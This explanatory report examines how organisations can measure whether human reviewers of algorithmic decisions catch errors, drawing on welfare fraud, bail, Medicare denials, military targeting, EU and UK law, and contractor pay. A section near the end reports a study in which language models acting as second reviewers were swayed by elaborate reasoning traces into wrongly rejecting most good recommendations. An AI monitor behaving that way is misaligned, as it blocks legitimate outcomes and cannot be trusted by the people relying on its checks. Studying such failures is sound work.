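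The US tax authority similarly runs two kinds of audit, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022). Operational audits collect unpaid tax, and research audits estimate how much tax people fail to pay. The research audits also supply training data for a model that helps choose the operational ones. A research audit usually brings in less money than one aimed at a likely evader, so a tax office that judged its staff by revenue would be tempted to cut the research.

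Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses random cases to check software that flags possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, caseworkers receive a mix of flagged and randomly chosen requests, without seeing a risk score or knowing which ones the software picked. DWP reports that the software is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk.

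The caseworkers don't know where a request came from, so deference to the software can't explain that result. But the same ratio can go with low or high precision, since three times 2% is 6% and three times 25% is 75%. The fairness assessment in DWP (2025) also counts a flag as correct if the caseworker refuses the payment, even when the refusal is wrong.

Random checks aren't always possible. An agency can check an honest person's payslips with little harm, but a judge can't release dangerous defendants at random to see what happens.

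### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest using differences between decision-makers instead, a method they call *contraction*. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, 180 of whom miss their hearings. The strict judge releases 800, 150 of whom miss theirs. To test an algorithm, a researcher takes the lenient judge's 900 and removes the 100 that the algorithm ranks as riskiest. If 50 of those 100 missed their hearings, 130 of the remaining 800 did. The algorithm does better than the strict judge with the same number of releases, and the researcher doesn't have to guess how any jailed person would have behaved.

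Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this idea to records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 9.9% fewer missed hearings. If the additional defendants jailed had been those the algorithm ranked riskiest, the reduction would have been 20.1%.

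The study is better known for estimating that an algorithm could cut missed hearings by about a quarter without jailing more people. That estimate is less certain because the algorithm would release people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to infer how those people would have behaved from similar defendants whom judges had released.

Contraction takes little work where the records already exist, but it needs many reviewers who differ in strictness and receive similar cases. It also assumes that lenient reviewers aren't unusually good at noticing things that are missing from the file. It can't assess cases that even the most lenient reviewer turns down. At the benefits agency, it could compare the software's ranking with caseworkers' choices among the candidates, but it would provide no information about the 99,800 people who never became candidates.

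A randomised trial can recover some of the missing information. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to officers without AI and 1,000 to officers with it. The officers without AI make 600 loans, of which 540 are repaid, and those with AI make 620, of which 575 are repaid. Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. But the two groups of applicants should be alike, so the officers with AI turn away about 35 fewer good borrowers, and they also make 15 fewer bad loans. D'Amour credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with proving that a trial can measure such differences.

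The same trial can't fully test the AI working alone. If the AI would lend to 100 people whom the officers refused, anywhere from none to all of them might default. The lender can only report that range, or narrow it by making some of the loans.

### A second reviewer who can't see the AI's answer

An organisation can also have a second person review a sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. This takes at least as long as the original review. The sample should include unflagged cases, as at DWP, because otherwise the second reviewer knows that the software flagged every case in it.

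Careful reviewers sometimes disagree even without AI, so the organisation needs a baseline. If reviewers working without AI disagree with each other on 10% of cases, but with AI-assisted reviewers on 18%, the AI has probably changed some decisions. Someone has to investigate the disputed cases to find out whether those changes were improvements.

A blind reviewer may be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 clinicians. For some of them, the researchers partly withheld the AI's potentially harmful predictions. This reduced the overall damage from automation bias but increased false negatives.

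Agreement among experts doesn't prove that a decision was right. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes with experts' consistent decisions where the consistency comes from expertise. In Michigan, two investigators could have agreed on a fraud finding only because both relied on the same averaged wages.

### Planting cases with known answers

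Planted cases test the reviewer directly. The agency could take closed files whose answers it has thoroughly established, disguise them and put them in the queue. It has to prepare the files, pay for the time reviewers spend on them and make sure that nobody acts on the results.

The agency needs two scores, one for agreeing with the AI's correct answers and one for recovering from its wrong ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured these separately by giving people puzzles for which the AI had six correct answers and four wrong ones. A caseworker who accepts every AI recommendation would get full marks on the first score and zero on the second.

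A few planted cases reveal little about one person. If a caseworker catches 15 out of 20 planted false positives, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted files, and the mistakes managers think to plant may be easier to spot than the ones the software makes. The mix of planted cases can also change which errors people make, as Epping and colleagues' experiments with blood cells showed.

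### Re-examining past decisions

To find out how often its final decisions are wrong, an organisation can draw a random sample of them and investigate each one far more thoroughly than the original reviewer did. If *p* is the expected share of wrongful actions among accepted candidates and *e* the acceptable margin of error, the sample needed for 95% confidence is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.02^2} \approx 456$$

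The agency must re-examine about 456 accepted candidates to estimate a 5% rate to within two percentage points. At two hours each, that is 912 hours of work. A margin of one point would require about 1,825 cases. These figures assume a large pool of decisions, but with the short list the agency accepts only 162 candidates in each period, so it would have to re-examine about 120 of them or combine several periods.

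A larger sample doesn't correct errors in the re-examination itself. If an auditor misses 10% of wrongful actions and marks 3% of sound ones as wrongful, the auditor will measure a true rate of 5% as about 7%, however many files they read.

The US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General used this method in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a study of Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare coverage. Experts re-examined a random sample of 250 refusals to approve care in advance, issued during one week by 15 of the largest insurers. They estimated that 13% of such refusals were for care that met Medicare's rules.

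The re-examination also found reasons for the insurers' decisions. Some insurers had demanded an X-ray before a more advanced scan, which Medicare's rules did not require, and others had asked for documents when the file already held enough evidence. But the official guidance was too vague to settle whether insurers could add such requirements, so even with the full file and a doctor's opinion, it can still be unclear whether a decision was wrong.

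### Why appeals undercount errors

Medicare Advantage insurers refused 1.5 million requests for advance approval in 2018 and overturned 86,193 of those refusals on appeal, or about 6%. If 13% of the refusals were wrong, that is about 195,000, more than twice the number overturned. The comparison is rough, since the 13% comes from one week in 2019 and insurers may overturn a refusal because the doctor has sent new evidence.

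More recent figures show that appeals alone can't establish how many refusals were wrong. PALTmed (2026), a medical association for long-term care, summarises the inspector general's review of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and insurers overturned 95% of those. If the appeals were all decided correctly, at least 17% of all refusals were wrong. But nobody reviewed the 82% that went unappealed, so the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 99%. The 95% rate shouldn't be applied to every refusal, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

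KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that the share of refusals appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024. If appeals succeeded at the same rate in both years, that rise alone would increase reversals by about half.

The success rate of appeals is hard to interpret too. For inpatient rehabilitation, it ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*. The insurer at 86% may refuse carelessly or hear appeals fairly, and the one at 14% may decide well the first time or rarely admit mistakes.

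### What a low override rate means

These two invented teams both reject 2% of the software's recommendations:

| | Precise software, careful reviewers | Less precise software, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False positives | 25 | 200 |
| Candidates rejected | 20 | 20 |
| False positives among those rejected | 20 | 4 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrongful actions | 5 | 196 |
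| Wrongful share of accepted candidates | 0.5% | 20% |

Reviewers can tell these teams apart by re-examining accepted candidates, and they need far fewer than 456. A random sample of 50 would probably contain about ten wrongful actions from the second team and none from the first.

However, re-examination alone would not expose a team that approves everything unread while its software happens to be 99.5% precise. That team's wrongful share is also 0.5%, but it will rise as soon as the software gets worse. Planted false positives would expose the team, because it would catch none of them, while the careful reviewers would catch about 80%.

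Reviewers may also agree with software to protect themselves. Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 50%. Albright finds the results consistent with judges using the recommendation to deflect blame if a released defendant commits a violent crime. Giving reviewers more time per case would do little to change this behavior.

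A high override rate does not show that reviewers improve decisions either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) make this point in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, and Hoffman and colleagues found the same with hiring managers. Kleinberg and colleagues found signs of similar mistakes by judges in New York. They trained a model to predict whether judges would release a defendant, then ranked defendants by that prediction. Releasing defendants in that order led to better results than the judges' actual decisions, which suggests that when judges departed from their usual pattern, they were mostly responding to noise.

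### When the truth about a target is never established

Several of these methods are hard to use in war. A strike may destroy the evidence and kill the people who could explain who was in the building. The ICRC adds that opponents use deception, and that hostile interference can make software fail in ways its operators can't detect. Nobody can attack unflagged buildings at random to estimate recall, and a planted target that every reviewer missed could lead to a real strike. Planted cases therefore belong in exercises, like those the US Army already runs with Maven.

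An army can still re-examine a random sample of its decisions. Officers from outside the unit could read each file as it stood before the strike and say whether they would have approved the target, without being told what the software recommended or what happened next. This tests the decision against the information available at the time, so it works even if the outcome is never known. A separate team could then use later satellite images, hospital records and survivors' accounts to look for information missing from the file.

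Some cases will stay unresolved, and the army should report them as unresolved. Suppose a team examines 200 strikes and confirms that 120 targets were military and 10 were not, but can't settle the other 70. The share of wrong targets is then between 5% and 40%. If the army left out the unresolved cases, it would report about 8%, which could be far too low.

The people who approve strikes also control most of the records, so outsiders can't tell whether a sample was random or a file is complete. An inspector with security clearance could draw the sample from a log that the unit can't edit. Outside groups such as Airwars can check for deaths that the official records omit, but they usually can't see why an officer approved a target.

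### What to publish beside throughput

US health insurers must now publish some figures on advance approvals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* lists among them the shares of requests approved, denied and approved on appeal. Readers can't tell from these figures how many unappealed denials were wrong. An organisation that wanted to publish decision quality could report the measures below, with sample sizes and margins of error. Several of these measures can be used to check one another. For example, reviewers who reject candidates at random to raise their override rate will also reject planted real cases.

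| Measure | How an organisation could game it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful actions in a random sample of accepted candidates, with unresolved cases shown separately | Re-examine the files superficially, or leave out unresolved cases |
| Real cases found per 1,000 randomly investigated people who were not flagged | Investigate carelessly, so that few missed cases turn up |
| Planted false positives caught and planted real cases accepted | Plant obvious mistakes, or warn reviewers |
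| Disagreement with blind second reviewers, and who was right | Let the reviewers confer, or use second reviewers who follow the same faulty rule |
| Override rate, with the share of sampled overrides that were correct | Reject doubtful cases to meet a target, or sample only the easy overrides |
| Median review time and the share of reviews under a stated minimum | Leave files open on the screen |
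| Share of actions appealed, share reversed and time to a decision | Make appeals difficult, or settle complaints before they count as appeals |

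## Can rules, workload limits or contracts protect the quality of decisions?

An organisation could publish all of those measures and still give its reviewers 72 seconds per candidate. A law, a workload limit or a well-written contract might force it to do better.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and public benefits but not those used only for military purposes. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

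The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A caseworker could argue that support includes enough time. But the next paragraph, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, preserves the organisation's freedom to organise its own resources, so a manager could reply that staffing is up to the agency.

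Article 14 sets only one numerical requirement. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. In the face recognition experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers accepted 21% of the hardest false matches. If two reviewers made their mistakes independently, both would accept about 4% of those matches. But photographs that fool one person will often fool another, so the real figure would probably be between 4% and 21%.

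These duties do not apply yet because an amending law delayed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before the Act's general start date. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one was ready, and it concerned developers' quality management.

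Even with standards, compliance may be hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still difficult to define when oversight is "effective", or when a reviewer understands a system well enough. For example, an agency could train its caseworkers on automation bias and record their attendance without changing the pace of their work.

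### Following a score under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

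The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, makes this harder. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit information company. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions, much as Workday says about employers. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

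So a decision may still fall under Article 22 if the person involved merely follows a score. But the case was about one company's score and another company's decision, and the court gave no figure for how much checking would be enough. How often people override a score is also an imperfect test, since careful and inattentive reviewers can have the same override rate.

### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

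The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* amended Britain's version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general ban on significant automated decisions with a more permissive system of safeguards.

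The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, is working out what "meaningful" human involvement requires and has published draft guidance for consultation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that reviewers should be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and that designing the system does not count as involvement. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* adds that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

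The UK definition gives organisations a reason to overstate their human review, because an agency that can describe its caseworkers' review as meaningful avoids the safeguards for automated decisions, such as the right to contest them. The AI Act doesn't create this incentive in the same way. Adding a human reviewer does not stop a system from being high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*.

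None of these three laws sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. A minimum review time would be easy to enforce from computer logs, but reviewers could easily game it, and it would waste time on simple cases. A regulator could instead ask an organisation to show what share of planted false positives its reviewers catch at their normal pace.

### Can oversight rules do harm?

Ben Green, an American scholar of government technology, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He argues that the policies also make matters worse by giving a false sense of security. An agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who checks it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Naito cites a similar idea from the researcher Madeleine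 Elish, who uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the responsibility without having real control.

Reviewers do catch errors, as the volunteers who compared faces and the law students who checked default judgments did. Removing reviewers because their work is imperfect would let those errors through.

Both arguments can be right about the same system. If a wrongful action again does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, acting on all 1,000 names on the benefits agency's long list without review would produce 450 correct decisions and 550 wrongful ones, for a net value of −650. Hurried review helps by raising this to −452.5, but the agency would do better still by not using the list. Green's objection applies if officials treat the improvement from −650 as a reason to adopt the system.

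Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification and approve or reject it. An agency would have to do much more than name a reviewer. The safeguard could still fail if the agency tested its caseworkers at six minutes per candidate and then gave them 72 seconds after approval.

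### Thresholds and caps

The agency doesn't need a new law to limit its caseworkers' workload. It could raise the software's threshold, or it could cap the number of candidates each caseworker reviews. With 20 hours of review time, six minutes per candidate and the same error rates as before, the results would be:

| Limit | Correct actions | Wrongful actions | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: 1,000 candidates at 72 seconds each | 427.5 | 440 | −452.5 |
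| Higher threshold: only the 200 highest scores | 152 | 10 | 132 |
| Cap: 200 of the 1,000 at random, and the agency drops the rest | 85.5 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Cap: 200 of the 1,000 at random, and the agency acts on the rest without review | 445.5 | 467.5 | −489.5 |

A cap can therefore be worse than no limit if the agency stops payments to everyone its caseworkers don't reach. If caseworkers instead start with the highest scores and the agency drops the remaining cases, the cap has the same effect as the higher threshold. Unlike a fixed threshold, it also adjusts automatically when caseworkers are on leave.

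Naito suggests using an institution's own records to cap reviewers' workload. Managers would plot daily workload against error rates, keep workload below the point where errors begin to rise, and use planted cases to check for any later decline in accuracy. The patent office's decision in 2010 to give examiners two more hours per application is modest evidence that such a limit would help. But a cap makes careful work possible without ensuring it, since a caseworker with 40 files could still skim them.

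### More time for high-stakes cases

Suppose the agency would stop payments to 100 of the 1,000 people if it accepted their cases, but would only send the other 900 a letter asking for payslips. It could spend six minutes on each of the 100, leaving 40 seconds for each of the others. If 45% of each group are real cases and the catch rate falls in a straight line as before, the agency would wrongly stop about 14 people's payments instead of 44, but would send about 30 more unnecessary letters.

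The total number of mistakes stays the same, but 30 of them become much less serious. That is an improvement if the agency knows in advance which mistakes would do the most harm, but it may not. The cleaner's file, for example, doesn't show that she has no savings and will fall behind with her rent. An agency short of staff would also be tempted to classify more of its decisions as low-stakes.

### Limiting what people submit

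A patent office or a court can't raise a threshold, because outsiders decide how much work to send it. Naito's proposal, Flow-by-Flow, limits the load on such institutions without anyone judging whether a submission is good. Software could make mistakes in that judgement, and having people make it would use up the time the limit was meant to save.

The proposal first estimates the work that a submission will cause by counting things such as its pages, claims and references. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is each count divided by the usual count in that field, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is a weight, the score is

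$$S = \prod_i \max(1, x_i)^{w_i}$$

If all the weights are one, an ordinary patent application scores 1, and one with twice the usual number of claims and four times the usual length scores 8. A short text can't offset a long list of claims.

The institution then caps the total hours its reviewers work in each period. A submission within ordinary limits goes straight into the queue. One that scores above the limit, or exceeds its author's allowance, must pass an extra step that takes some of an identified person's time. In Naito's illustration, that person waits at an office for two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the limit, so a submission at eight times the limit would require 16 hours. Naito does not recommend this wait and uses it only to show that the requirements can be met together.

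Waiting raises serious problems of fairness because it is harder for people who are disabled, live far away or can't afford to miss work, while a wealthy company can pay someone to wait. If an application was worth $10,000 to a company and scored twice the limit, and the company paid someone $30 an hour to wait, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours before the company gave up. Naito suggests exemptions for hardship, a maximum wait and priority for urgent proceedings, and accepts that a cap is far harder to justify in a court, where access is a right.

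Naito defends the cap by arguing that overloaded institutions already ration review, but invisibly. They give everyone a cursory look, or judge people by their reputation, which also hurts those with the fewest advantages. This is a fair point, although a cursory look at least produces a decision. If submissions persistently exceed the cap, the queue grows without limit, and a delay of several years can be as bad as a refusal.

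The evidence for the proposal is a simulation with assumed growth rates. In the simulation, the proposal delayed overload by a median of three years compared with only hiring and training reviewers. Most of that advantage disappeared if applicants learned to get around the score within about six years, and they might learn much sooner. When the European Patent Office began charging extra in 2008 for applications with many claims, applicants wrote fewer claims but protected just as much. Even with the full proposal, half of all demand exceeded capacity after ten years in the median case, compared with 82% without it.

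A simple limit on submissions per person worked better. In 2026, one large website for research papers limited each person to two a month. But such limits can be challenged in court. The US patent office adopted a rule in 2007 restricting the number of claims per application, then withdrew it in 2009 after a lawsuit.

### AI as a second reviewer

If people don't have time to check every candidate, another AI could check some of them. Naito objects that someone then has to check the second AI, at least where a person remains accountable for the result. The second AI could still be useful if its errors are few and well understood.

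*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models in this role. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that was supposed to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service, and the models had to accept or reject the recommendation. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and a customer review that revealed the problem was always on the screen. The researchers varied the assistant's claims about what it had checked, from none to a long account of each step, called a trace.

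An impressive trace made the models reject more good recommendations rather than accept more bad ones. When the customer reviews didn't name the restaurant they were about, the models accepted 1.4% of the bad recommendations without a trace and none with a detailed one. But they wrongly rejected 39% of the good recommendations without a trace and 60% with a detailed one. In signal detection terms, the models' ability to tell good recommendations from bad (*d′*) hardly changed, and they rejected recommendations on less evidence.

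Chen and colleagues work out the cost for 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad:

| | No trace | Detailed trace |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations accepted | 7 | 0 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 195 | 300 |
| Cost if both mistakes cost 1 unit | 202 | 300 |
| Cost if accepting a bad one costs 15 units | 300 | 300 |

The detailed trace prevents seven bad acceptances but causes 105 bad rejections, so it is worth having only if a bad acceptance does more than 15 times as much harm as a bad rejection. This threshold rises as bad recommendations become rarer. With the same error rates, it would be 60 times on the agency's short list, where only 20% of candidates are false positives.

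Individual models differed widely from these averages. With the most elaborate trace, one model wrongly rejected 96% of good recommendations, up from 58%, and was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The rate rose much less for two Claude models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Labelling each customer review with the name of its restaurant cut the worst model's rate from 96% to 65%. An organisation can therefore avoid many wrong rejections by choosing the model carefully and labelling its evidence.

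At the benefits agency, an AI with the no-trace error rates would handle about 98 of the 200 candidates on the short list, nearly all of them real cases. Caseworkers could then spend almost 12 minutes on each of the other 102. But if the agency stopped payments to the 98 without human review, it would be making the kind of decision that Article 22 restricts. The error rates also might not hold at the agency, because the restaurant tasks always included the decisive evidence. The cleaner's file doesn't contain her employer's explanation, so a second AI couldn't clear her by rereading it.

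### Paying contractors for good decisions

If a contractor runs the software and the review, its fee affects how careful it will be. Suppose that each stopped payment saves the agency £200 on paper, whether or not the person was honest, and that people overturn 10% of wrongful actions on appeal. The contractor can choose between the short list with careful review and the long list with hurried review:

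| How the agency pays | Fee for the short list | Fee for the long list |
|---|---|---|
| £10 for each person flagged | £2,000 | £10,000 |
| 10% of the saving | £3,240 | £17,350 |
| £20 for each action that nobody overturns on appeal | £3,220 | £16,470 |
| £20 for each correct action, minus £40 for each wrongful one | £2,640 | −£9,050 |

A contractor paid per flag can earn more just by lowering the threshold for flagging a case. Paying per saving at least requires the contractor to obtain a decision, but it rewards wrongful actions as much as correct ones. It also encourages the contractor to pursue people with large benefits who seem unlikely to challenge a decision.

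Withholding payment for decisions overturned on appeal barely changes a contractor's fees when few people appeal. The contractor could also protect its income by making appeals slow or confusing. Audits, like those in Medicare's WISeR pilot, therefore matter most for the decisions that nobody challenges.

Only the last contract in the table makes the short list more profitable. Under that contract, the agency would have to re-examine a random sample of actions to find out which were right, and scale the fee accordingly. The agency, not the contractor, should draw the sample and choose the auditor. A contractor might still pursue only the easiest cases, as Campbell's employment-office staff did when managers rated them by placements. The agency could guard against this by also investigating a random sample of people whom the contractor never flagged. A small company might also go bankrupt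 before it paid a large penalty.

In work that Naito cites, Bastani and Cachon show that paying individual reviewers for accuracy gets more expensive as the software improves. Suppose that checking a candidate properly takes effort worth £2 to a caseworker, and that the agency pays a bonus for each confirmed false positive the caseworker finds. If one candidate in five is a false positive, a £10 bonus covers the effort. If only one in 100 is, the bonus has to be £200. The agency could cut it to about £18 by making one candidate in ten a planted false positive, but its caseworkers would then spend a tenth of their time on cases that don't need a decision.
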